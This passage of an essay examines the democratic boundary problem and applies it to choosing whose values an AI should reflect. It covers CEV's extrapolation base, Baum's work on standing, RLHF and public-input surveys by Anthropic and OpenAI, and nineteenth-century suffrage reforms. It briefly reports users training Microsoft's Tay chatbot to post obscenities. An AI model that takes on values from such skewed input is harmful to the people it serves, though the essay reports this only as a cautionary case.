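Part of this disagreement is about the word "democracy". Schumpeter could condemn the South's racism and still call the South a democracy, because he used the word for a method of choosing rulers. But a definition can't fix another problem with his argument. He wrote that all that matters is whether "the society in question" accepts the exclusion. Black southerners lived in that society, and if we count them, it is doubtful that the society accepted their exclusion, but if we don't, we have assumed that they do not belong. Whelan's regress applies here too, since a people cannot define itself until something has settled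 who is in it.

The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks, because children outgrow an age limit but a racial bar lasts for life. A society can be wrong about whether a group can use the vote intelligently, since that is partly a question of fact. Still, Schumpeter was right that anyone who defends an age limit needs a reason that would not also exclude many adults.

He was writing about states, but his rule would also let the two people in the earlier example who control the machine declare themselves the people. If they gave their two volitions equal weight, they would pass his test, just as a well-run Bolshevik party would have.

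### Reasons to keep an old boundary

Inherited boundaries have better defenses than Schumpeter's. One is that nobody has a better principle for drawing them. Whelan and Dahl both doubted that democratic theory could settle who belongs, and if they were right, someone who wants to redraw a boundary cannot claim that democracy requires it. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants a change. But it doesn't show that the existing boundary has any merit, because the same defense would apply to any other boundary once it was in place. We can also know that one boundary is bad without knowing which is best. Dahl had no complete theory of the demos, but he was confident that the South had defined its own wrongly.

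A different defense of existing boundaries is that working institutions depend on them. Song defends the state in this way, by appeal to rights, solidarity and accountable representatives. This defense can justify keeping a border as long as moving it would damage working institutions inside it. But it can't justify denying the vote to people who already live there. The courts and legislatures of the South already governed its black population, and letting black people vote did not require moving a border.

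People also use boundaries to coordinate. Each government expects the others to treat the present border as the border, much as drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone else does. A border can serve this purpose even if it was never a good one. A government that ignored it might start a war, which is a strong reason not to move a border unilaterally. But the need to coordinate is no reason to refuse a change that everyone concerned has accepted, and it gives little help when people's expectations differ. In Northern Ireland, for example, unionists can appeal to the border that partition created in 1921, and nationalists to the undivided island before it.

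These defenses support old boundaries as working rules, which people can drop when the rules stop working. Arrhenius suggests reading Whelan's discussion of territory, nationality, culture and geography this way. He finds it hard to believe that anyone has seriously proposed these criteria as part of a democratic ideal.

### What the territorial principle leaves out

The *territorial principle*, as Arrhenius states it, takes existing states as given and includes everyone who lives in a state or was born there. He agrees with Whelan that it gives no answer when the border itself is in dispute, because who is included depends on where the border lies. Some of the world's bloodiest conflicts are about such borders. The principle also applies only to states, although people might want to run a company, a family or a world body democratically.

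Arrhenius's main objection applies even if nobody disputes any border. He imagines a referendum in which Americans choose to hold nuclear tests where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. By the territorial principle, he writes, this decision would be "democratically impeccable", because everyone entitled to vote could do so. In his early paper, he also claimed that the decision would be democratically *better* than testing in Nevada, since the principle gives no weight to what Mexicans think.

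That further claim goes too far. The principle does not stop Americans from caring about Mexicans, and if they had chosen Nevada, the decision would have been just as democratic. A defender of the principle could also say that the border test was wrong because it killed people, whoever had voted on it. Giving Mexicans an equal vote might not have saved them, since Americans outnumber them by more than two to one. But the example shows that a government can follow the principle perfectly while shifting the harm from a decision onto people who have no say in it. Politicians may be tempted to do this, because the people they harm cannot vote them out.

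Sweden's elected parliament controlled where the Barsebäck nuclear plant was built, and Danes had hardly any influence over that choice, the rules for maintaining the plant or the eventual decision to close it. All of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometers of the site. Arrhenius thinks Danes would arguably have carried most of the burden of a serious accident, though he admits that they could lobby the Swedes, whose laws protected free speech.

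The Swedes' position differed somewhat from that of his imagined Americans, because Malmö, Lund, Helsingborg and Landskrona lie within the same 40 kilometers. Swedish voters therefore had their own reasons to want a safe plant, which gave the Danes some indirect protection. The Danes would have had less if the plant had threatened only Copenhagen.

The name "boundary problem" may make territory seem more important than it is. *Proximity Principle Adieu*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's volume, objects that because boundaries are first of all lines on a map, the name suggests that location should come first in deciding who may vote. Arrhenius answers an earlier version of this objection by saying that he uses "boundary" for any kind of limit, material or immaterial. An extrapolation base has a boundary only in this broader sense, since no line on a map has to separate the people inside it from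 the people outside.

### "The people who are still alive"

Yudkowsky defends basing CEV on a group that already exists, though he does not defend using existing states. In the Arbital entry, he calls "the people who are still alive" a simple "Schelling circle" that includes everyone in the current political process.

A Schelling point, or focal point, is named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Two friends who lose each other in a foreign city and have no phones might both go to the main railway station, even if a café would be nearer, because each expects the other to think of the station. A focal point works because it stands out to everyone, and it may have no other advantage.

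Yudkowsky's argument starts with two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, and neither would accept a figure in between. But they could agree to give the AI a sound method of weighing evidence and let it work out the mass. They would find it easier to agree on the method before the AI has produced an answer.

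People who want different things from a superintelligence are in a similar position. Until the AI has extrapolated anyone's volition, Alice has no evidence that hers deserves extra weight, and if she demands it anyway, Bob can too. They have to agree on some rule, or they end up in what Yudkowsky calls a "slap-fight" over who gets to rule the world. Giving every living person equal weight is an obvious rule that singles nobody out.

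This looks a little like Rawls's original position, but Alice knows much more. She knows whether she is rich, what her religion is and whether she works for the company building the AI, though not what the AI will conclude. If her religion has few followers, she may suspect that most people would not share it however much they knew. She can then foresee that equal weights will favor other people's wishes over hers.

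The commenter who listed rival circles below the entry makes a related objection. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that she has no reason to fight. Equal weights would instead reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. Among eight billion people, a company's 5,000 employees would together have less than a millionth of the total weight. The commenter compares the choice to that of a world dictator who wants to behave decently. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could justifiably object to either.

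The commenter grants that if a superintelligence created enough wealth, even a tiny share would satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their wishes for it can conflict however much wealth there is.

### Who is outside the circle?

Yudkowsky gives three main reasons for leaving out other mammals. We might be wrong to think we should include them, and if we are right, our extrapolated volitions can decide to include them later. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things. Finally, it seems fair to ask people who care about animals to use some of their own influence to protect them, since others may not care.

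Yudkowsky notices that the first two reasons would work just as well for a project that wanted to extrapolate only its own contributors. The contributors might be wrong to include everyone else, and everyone else might want terrible things. To avoid justifying such a project, he relies on fairness among the people who have to agree. Mammals are not sponsoring the project or allowing it to go ahead, and they are unlikely to get angry about being left out. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are not here to withdraw their support, and the dead cannot object. Yudkowsky writes that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if the AI ignores him.

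Like Szilard, small children and uncontacted tribes cannot object to the project, but Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the powerless dead, that the living will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offense, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. But living animals will be present in that future too, and the dead also have relatives. Apart from simplicity, the case for including children and uncontacted tribes rests mostly on the judgment that ignoring them would be worse than ignoring Szilard. Most people would probably agree, but this is a moral judgment about who matters, and it doesn't follow from the need to coordinate.

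Yudkowsky's test for CEV shows why this is a problem. He asks what the ancient Greeks could have done, if they had invented superintelligence, that would not have ruined the future by our standards. He is thinking of their values, such as a love of glorious death in battle, but they would also have needed to choose a base. If Athenians had looked for a simple circle that included everyone in their political process, they would have chosen the adult male citizens and left out women, slaves and resident foreigners. The citizens could have agreed on this quickly and sincerely, because each expected citizens to decide.

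Which group seems the obvious one to include also depends on who is negotiating. A company might think first of its users, or of its shareholders in proportion to their shares. If the American and Chinese governments bargained over a joint project, they might find it as natural to give each country half the weight as to give each person an equal share. Because China has about four times as many people as the United States, an even split between the countries would give each American about four times as much weight as each Chinese person, and would give people in other countries none.

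"Everyone alive" does have an advantage over these alternatives, because a project would find it hard to adjust the list in its own favor. Yudkowsky gives up part of this advantage when he considers what to do if 90% of humanity turned out to be selfish. In his example, they would want to be able to own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, he suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately and letting them accept or reject the result of extrapolating everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down.

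The contributors could not choose the outcome, and their veto might protect the artificial people, who would have no weight in the base. But each contributor's say would depend on the size of her contribution. Size could mean what she actually did, what one could have expected her to achieve, or how much she did relative to what she could have done, and contributors could argue at length over which to use. Yudkowsky defends the veto by saying that "our own power may not be used against us". A child in an uncontacted tribe has as much at stake as any contributor, but she has no veto because she has no such power.

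### Adding people later

Yudkowsky can reply that leaving someone out at the start need not be final. The AI could include Szilard later if a supermajority of extrapolated volitions favored doing so as kind or just. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant defends equal weights in a similar way, arguing that they are simple and less likely to cause controversy, and that an AI that started with them could later defer to a more sophisticated weighting.

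This makes mistakes of exclusion less serious, as long as the people in the base want to correct them. Yudkowsky thinks that including mammals by mistake might be harder to undo, and he has a point, since the mammals could use their weight to oppose their removal. But those wrongly left out have no say in whether they are admitted. If admission requires a two-thirds supermajority, Szilard stays out even when 60% want him in. In the Athenian case, the slaves' admission would have depended on whether their owners, once extrapolated, wanted to let them in.

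## Whom have AI researchers and developers counted so far?

The Athenian case is imaginary, but engineers already build AI systems that take their values from a group of people, and someone has to choose the group. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of *standing*. Designers must also decide how to find out what each member values (*measurement*) and how to combine the answers (*aggregation*). In CEV, standing determines the extrapolation base, extrapolation is a method of measurement, and the weights are part of aggregation. Baum compares standing to the democratic boundary problem in a footnote that cites Arrhenius, so this part of the analogy between voters and AI has a published source.

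Baum found that writers on AI ethics had mostly studied measurement, while economists and political scientists who study group decisions had mostly worked on aggregation. Proposals for AI tended to refer to "humanity" without specifying which humans. One proposal was for machines to imitate "morally praiseworthy human behavior", which leaves the designer to decide whose behavior deserves praise.

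His main example is a driverless car that learns how fast to drive from the people who ride in it. Driving faster saves them time, but driving slower saves energy and benefits almost everyone else. He cites a study in which programming alone changed a car's energy efficiency per mile by 13%, which adds up to a large difference across all the world's cars. The car's speed also affects the people who breathe the polluted air, but the car doesn't learn from them.

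It is harder to decide whether to count some other groups. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks leaving them out may do little damage if their parents have standing, though the young tend to hold different views, for instance about gay people. Future generations lack that protection, because most people care less about the distant future than about the present. Farm animals are a more immediate case, since robots already manage livestock in some places. A robot that learned only from farm managers might treat the animals worse than human workers do. One that also learned from the animals might treat them better, or conclude that it should set them free.

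AI systems might deserve standing too, but if each copy of a system counted equally, owners could make enough copies to outvote every human. Baum suggests that excluding AI systems for this reason would be like apartheid, when South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The comparison has a weakness, since black South Africans were not created to win an election and AI copies could be. One vote per copy could therefore give control to whoever owned the most computers.

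Baum says designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because they must first decide how it will do so. He concludes that designers cannot avoid making ethical judgments by consulting society, as some may hope to. Others may want to consult society because they believe people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum thinks this reason still holds, though less strongly, because designers who consult other people still impose a view about whom to consult, but impose less than if they chose all the values themselves.

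A utilitarian AI would consult nobody, but its designers would still have to decide whose happiness it should count. If it counted future people's happiness, it might act much like an AI that consulted people and gave future people standing. Baum thinks the decision to count future people could matter more than the choice between the two designs.

### Choosing members to get a result

A designer could work out which definition of society would produce the values she wants and then adopt that definition. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that she might find a respectable argument for it. For example, counting only people now alive is defensible, and so is counting future generations. A designer could choose either for its likely result, and outsiders could not tell from the definition alone.

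Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the person acting prefers. By this definition, the campaign for women's suffrage was a manipulation, though a good one. We therefore need a standard for telling good changes of membership from bad ones. He points out that this standard can't come from society's combined values, because those depend on who is a member. He mentions the all-affected and all-subjected principles as possible sources but does not choose between them.

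His argument also raises a problem for Yudkowsky's choice to count the people now alive, because earlier violence has shaped who they are. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity if others had not killed so many of them. He adds that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so weighting living people equally would give those concerns less influence than they might have had. Correcting for this would be difficult because imported diseases also killed many people in the Americas, and nobody knows how many descendants the dead would have had.

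### Members by default

Many developers choose whose views to count without presenting this as a choice. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to rely on combining people's views, often only implicitly.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an extreme case. It learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, so in effect only they counted, and those who sent more messages had more influence. A persistent minority taught it to post obscenities. Seth Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better. That would have changed how Tay aggregated users' input, but people who did not use Twitter would still have had no standing.

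Developers now use more controlled methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers those raters would prefer. In constitutional AI, the developer trains it to follow a written list of principles. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* argues that people often mistake these techniques for answers to the question of whose values to use. A company could ask either moral philosophers or the public to rate answers or write the principles. Having many raters doesn't make a model democratic, because the right people may still not be among them.

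### Experts or stakeholders?

The same paper compares "epistocratic" approaches, which take an AI's values from moral theories or experts, with "democratic" ones, which take them from stakeholders. If we knew which moral views were correct, we could justify an AI's rules by showing that they followed from those views. But we lack this justification, because reasonable people disagree about which moral views are correct and whether any are. Democratic approaches try to justify the rules politically instead.

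Part of the case for participation is that it may produce better results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups. A defender of this view would still have to show that participation makes people better off, since voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests.

Crowds might also be better at finding the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and about 99.9% of the time with 1,001. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. The paper adds that experts could vote among themselves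 and use the same theorem. It also points out that the theorem assumes there is a right answer, which people who start from moral uncertainty may not be entitled to assume.

The *non-instrumental* case is that people who impose values on others through an AI may be coercing them illegitimately, whatever the results. Suppose your shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. The people who wrote its rules have limited what you can do with it, even though it gives you no order. The paper argues that this amounts to coercion only if you have no reasonable alternative. The rule might coerce you if everyone has to shop through that one assistant, but if you can easily switch to another or go to the butcher, it coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does.

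Supporters of democratic alignment would therefore have to show that an AI's rules can coerce its users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way. The paper finds difficulties with each claim. Experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people always had several differently aligned AIs to choose from. They might also justify their rules with a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be correct.

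A democratic procedure has its own rules, such as equal votes or inclusive discussion, and some of the people affected might reasonably reject them. The paper calls this a "bootstrapping problem". It resembles Whelan's regress but concerns how people decide as well as who decides. People might also agree on so little that developers would have to add their own rules, which would again risk coercion. The paper concludes that neither approach may be sufficient alone. For at least some uses, it favors combining expert judgment with public participation and preventing any one AI, or a set of similarly aligned ones, from becoming unavoidable.

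The paper mentions everyone affected by an AI's alignment only as an example of who the stakeholders might be. It doesn't argue for choosing this group over others, and its argument from coercion seems to support a smaller one. The assistant that refuses to buy meat might coerce the shopper, but it also affects farmers and butchers who never use it. The all-affected principle would include them too, while an argument about coercing users would include only the shopper. The driverless car raises the same problem, since a speed limit restricts the rider but affects everyone who breathes the air. The hybrid approach would still need a rule for deciding which of these people to invite.

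### Whom the companies asked

AI companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 American adults propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in 19 countries about the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues reused that survey's answers and ran a follow-up study for OpenAI.

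| Exercise | People | Where they lived | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 | United States | Proposed rules, many written by participants |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries, with about a third in the US | Four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| Hitzig and colleagues, 2026 follow-up | 685 from the 2025 survey and 297 new | 31 countries for the new participants | Three answers to each of up to 20 prompts |

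In each case, the organizers chose whom to ask. Anthropic and its partner chose a sample to resemble the adult population of the United States, although people all over the world use chatbots. OpenAI recruited more widely but accepted only people who could read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Most of the world's people don't read English. Americans made up about a third of OpenAI's sample but only about 4% of the world's population.

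OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". A sample of a thousand people can't represent humanity in that sense. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample was small and that the reading requirement introduced selection bias, which a larger sample with the same requirement would also have.

The organizers also controlled the agenda, to different degrees, and as with Arrhenius's buses, what people had a chance to influence depended on the options they were given. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could write rules for the others to vote on. A speech published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office, describes another exercise involving OpenAI, in which 1,000 survey participants in the United States helped set the agenda for an online forum. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the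 answers for people to rank. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but Hitzig and colleagues report that nobody else rated these criteria.

### What their answers changed

Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that its participants favored, which overlapped with the company's own by about half. In 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models, but it did not replace its own list with the public's whole list.

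OpenAI used a model to predict which answers the Model Spec would favor, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The result depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI admits that this interpretation was not neutral because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced it. The figure also does not measure how often people outside the sample would have agreed.

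Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some for its next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the higher-level rules, especially those that apply across its platform. It had some good reasons for caution. For example, people who compare individual answers may not consider whether a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. But participants only gave their views. They never voted on the final proposals, and OpenAI did not check with them that it had understood what they wanted.

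The 2026 work produced a public dataset and a way of scoring models, but the researchers reported no change to any model. Hitzig and colleagues collected about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated, and made a short list of two to four compatible criteria for each prompt. They warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views in the sample. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted answers to avoid religious commentary, while another wanted them to explain the Islamic context. The short list included a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, but not the Islamic context. Few people in rural Senegal read English, so the survey's language requirement would have excluded most of the people whose marriages the prompt concerned.

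The follow-up gives some evidence about people outside the original sample. When the criteria scored one answer above another, both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore predicted newcomers' choices about as well as those of the people who had helped write them. But there were only 297 newcomers, and the study used 140 of the roughly 1,000 prompts. Moderate agreement about chatbot answers is weak evidence that the two groups would want the same things from a more powerful AI.

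These exercises collected people's present opinions about current models, mostly after a short look at a few examples. None tried to find out anyone's extrapolated volition. OpenAI says future work should give people more context and more time to deliberate. Even then, people's opinions could be far from their extrapolated volition.

Exclusion also matters less here, because people OpenAI did not survey can still complain about its chatbot or use another one. OpenAI's reading requirement was also practical, because people had to understand the answers they were ranking. A superintelligence that extrapolated people's volitions would not need them to read anything, so its builders could not use that reason to exclude anyone.

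They would still have to decide whom to include before the AI consulted anyone, as the companies did. OpenAI asked people in Kenya to judge chatbot answers, but it had already excluded Kenyans who read only Swahili.

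## How did excluded people win the vote?

Kenyans who read only Swahili had no vote on whether OpenAI's survey should include them. Most people in early nineteenth-century Britain were in a similar position, since only Parliament could widen the electorate and they could not vote for its members. Yet within about a century Parliament had given the vote to almost every adult. If an AI's extrapolation base starts small, the people outside it will also have to hope that those inside let them in, so it matters why British voters let others in.

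Existing voters had an obvious reason not to extend the vote to others. As Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle Adieu*, every new voter dilutes existing votes. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, cite estimates of 344,000 to 450,000 voters before the Great Reform Act of 1832 and 620,000 to 800,000 afterwards. At the midpoints of these ranges, the Act cut an existing voter's share of the total by about 40%.

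Before the Act passed, some of the people it would still exclude expected the new voters to help them. The *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, thought too well of human nature to believe that people who had won their own freedom would not help others win theirs. But Goodin quotes a historian who found that middle-class people, once they could vote, "wanted to conserve institutions which they had formerly been inclined to attack". The next major extension of the vote came 35 years later. Goodin suspects that people who dismiss the idea of giving affected foreigners a vote today are protecting the same kind of privilege.

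*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* sorts explanations for extending the vote into two groups. In redistributive theories, insiders lose from a wider electorate and accept it only to avoid something worse, such as a revolution. In collective-action theories, insiders want a public project they cannot pay for alone, so they give others the vote in return for help.

### Why not just pay people off?

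Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why the rich might not be able to prevent a revolution by giving the poor money. The poor know that the payments will stop once the threat of revolution passes. The vote is a more credible promise, because the poor can then tax the rich themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. A poor person earns 10 a year, and the heaviest practical tax on the rich would add 10. A revolution would destroy some property and leave each poor person with 16 a year. People value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so a steady income is worth ten times its annual amount. The chance that the poor are organized enough to revolt in any given year is *q*. The values below are for a poor person in a year when the poor are organized enough to revolt.

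| What happens | Total value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 |
| The rich pay this year only | 110 |
| The rich pay in every dangerous year | 110 + 90*q* |
| Revolution | 160 |
| The poor get the vote | 200 |

If *q* is 10%, payments in dangerous years are worth 119 to the poor, less than a revolution would be. The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they extend the vote. If *q* is 70%, the payments are worth 173. The poor accept them, and the rich keep power and pay nothing in quiet years. People who can often threaten a revolution are therefore less likely to get the vote, because the rich will have to keep paying them.

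Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its rulers responded with a welfare state, and landlords and a three-class voting system limited what ordinary people's votes could achieve. Democracy arrived only in 1919, after the army had collapsed.

The formal result in the paper, to which Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction in 2018, has a single threshold, which in this example is five dangerous years in nine. The rich extend the vote if dangerous years are rarer than that and make payments if they are more common. But suppose *q* is 20% and the rich offer payments now and the vote next time. If the poor believe them, the offer is worth about 174, so they accept. When the next dangerous year comes, the rich have the same reason to postpone again. If the poor expect endless postponement, the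 payments are worth only 128 and they revolt. Neither expectation is stable, and the clear prediction that the rich will extend the vote holds only if dangerous years are rarer than one in nine.

Acemoglu and Robinson draw their evidence from the histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Britain's Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed a sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park in July 1866. In Sweden, a strike and a broad suffrage movement preceded the reform of 1909. Conservatives blocked further reform in 1917 but gave way in 1918, when workers' protests seemed to threaten a revolution like Russia's.

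They also argue against two rival explanations. The first is that politicians extend the vote to win elections. But Disraeli's Conservatives lost the 1868 election after passing the 1867 Act, which had increased the number of voters by 145% in the boroughs but by only 45% in the counties, where the party was strongest. The second is that the elite came to believe in equality. But Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine since early in the century, and it is hard to see why these writers would have persuaded the British and French elites decades before the German and Swedish ones.

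These histories fit the theory, but four cases are too few to estimate how much the threat mattered. Britain had serious unrest without reform, including the Luddite riots of 1811 to 1816 and the Peterloo Massacre of 1819. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. In France, the revolution of 1848 led to votes for all men, but restrictions introduced in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million of them.

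### Riots and the election of 1831

Aidt and Franck tested the theory on a single election. From August 1830, farm laborers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. They signed threatening letters "Captain Swing", so the protests became known as the Swing riots. Most of the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform, with the Whigs in favor and nearly all the Tories against.

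Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many had happened within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats the Whigs won in 1831, allowing for each constituency's past votes, population, economy and voting rules. With each additional riot, the Whigs' share was 0.47 percentage points higher. The same riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election. They might have if rioters had simply been more active in places that already favored the Whigs.

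They write that this explains about half of the Whigs' gains, but by their figures it explains about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points each comes to 4.5 points. The Whigs' share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%.

Other methods gave larger estimates. When Aidt and Franck matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the difference was about 14 points. They also used distance to estimate the effect. The riots began near Sevenoaks, in Kent, and spread along the roads, so places that took longer to reach on foot had fewer of them. If distance affected the election only through the riots, this method isolates their effect. It gave 2.5 points for each riot, or 24 points for the average constituency. If that is right, the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots. The estimate seems high,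 and distance from Kent may have mattered in other ways, although Aidt and Franck allowed for several, such as links to London.

The rioters did not get the vote. Farm laborers had to wait until 1884. Aidt and Franck think voters feared an alliance between the rioters and middle-class radicals, and hoped a limited reform would satisfy the radicals. If so, the laborers' violence helped win the vote for people better off than they were, some of whom then opposed extending it further.

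The study covers one of five points at which the reform could have failed, and it does not explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. An earlier vote in the House of Commons, in March 1831, passed by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019) studied that vote in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* and found that violence in towns had some influence on members of Parliament, but violence in the countryside had none. Peaceful campaigning was important, and some members supported reform out of self-interest, especially if their counties stood to gain seats. The two results are compatible, since a farmer who had seen his neighbor's haystacks burn might react differently from a politician in London. Together they suggest that riots mainly influenced people who saw them.

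Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. The theory therefore applies beyond England, though we can infer little about the size of the effect in other places from one English election.

### When insiders gain from company

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that much of the elite could have wanted a larger electorate even if nobody had threatened them. Before reform, politicians won elections by handing out jobs, contracts and bribes. These favors went mostly to people whose votes were in doubt, and the rest of the elite got very little.

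Suppose 100 people can vote and the government has £100 to spend. Sixty of them always vote the same way, and the other 40 are swing voters. A politician can split the money among the swing voters, who get £2.50 each, or build a sewer that is worth £2 to everyone in the city. Swing voters prefer the money, so the sewer never gets built. If another 300 people get the vote, with the same proportion of swing voters, the £100 would be split among 160 swing voters. Each would get only 63p, so a politician who promises the sewer will win.

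Sixty of the original voters now get £2 instead of nothing, while the other 40 get £2 instead of £2.50. If the original 100 had voted on whether to admit the others, the proposal should have passed by 60 to 40. The numbers are invented, but they follow the logic of Lizzeri and Persico's model. The more valuable the sewer, the more likely a majority of the original voters are to want a bigger electorate.

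British cities badly needed sewers. Manchester grew by 47% in the 1820s and still had no member of Parliament. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. The rich could not escape it either. The statistician William Farr warned that epidemics from the east end of London would spread to the west and kill people there.

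Some reformers made a similar case for a wider franchise. In 1822 Lord John Russell told the House of Commons how its members had voted on spending he considered wasteful. Among members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people, 19 out of 20 had supported it, compared with only 47 out of 113 among members for boroughs with more than 5,000. Russell was campaigning for reform and chose which projects to count as wasteful, but his speech shows that he expected reform to help people who already had the vote.

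Lizzeri and Persico's main evidence is public spending. Local governments' share of government spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on water, drains and roads. Poor relief fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that new voters will take money from the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. But according to Lizzeri and Persico, taxes in 1900 were still below their 1800 level, so much of the rise came in the twentieth century and may have had more to do with the First World War.

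Lizzeri and Persico also found that Parliament made the electorate for poor relief less democratic while it was widening others. Crowds of poor people had attended the open meetings where some parishes decided on relief. Acts of 1818–19 and 1834 gave wealthier people up to six votes each on these decisions. People who received public assistance could not vote at all until 1917. Insiders seem to have welcomed new voters in decisions about drains, where everybody's interests were similar, and kept them out of decisions about who should pay for the poor.

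This evidence cannot show that the wider franchise caused the new spending, because cities were growing quickly at the same time and might have built sewers anyway. Lizzeri and Persico call their account complementary to the explanation based on the threat of revolution, and note that historians disagree about how serious that threat was. Prince Albert wrote, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke," after the great Chartist demonstration for the vote failed in 1848.

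War also made voters depend on people who couldn't vote. In 1918, Britain gave soldiers stationed abroad the vote for the first time, as Goodin notes in his chapter for Bowman's volume. The Act that did this also let men who had served in the war vote at 19, while other men had to be 21.

### How women won the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the British reforms of 1918 and 1928, which gave women the vote, mostly to changing attitudes. They also argue that insiders had less to lose, because women's votes would not move much money from the rich to the poor. Neither the threat of revolution nor the need for sewers explains votes for women very well. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that the suffragettes could have started a revolution, although they cut telegraph wires and bombed railway stations, and Emmeline Pankhurst, one of their leaders, thought that Parliament only responded to terror.

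Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) compares extensions of the vote around the world and finds a similar difference. He concludes that poorer men generally won the vote by fighting for it, and that once several parties were competing for votes, they treated women's suffrage as a way to win elections. Such comparisons cover many more cases than a study of one English election, but countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether unrest caused a reform or merely accompanied it. Aidt and Franck studied a single reform partly to avoid this difficulty.

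In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), a study of Britain, France and the United States, Dawn Teele argues that party leaders supported women's suffrage when they faced serious competition and expected women to vote for them. In France, many politicians on the secular left feared that women would vote as the Catholic Church told them to, and French women could not vote until 1945. A large, organized movement could change party leaders' calculations by showing them what they stood to gain. In 1912, for instance, the main British suffragist organization began to support Labour candidates. The histories are persuasive, but it is hard to know how much the movements achieved by themselves, because women had more reason to organize when they were already close to winning.

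In Switzerland, men decided the matter directly, because changing the federal constitution requires a referendum. In 1959 about 67% of the men who took part voted against letting women vote in federal elections. In 1971 about 66% voted in favor. No revolution had threatened them in the meantime, but several cantons had let women vote in local matters, so men elsewhere could see what happened. In 1969 women marched on the capital, Bern, after the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage.

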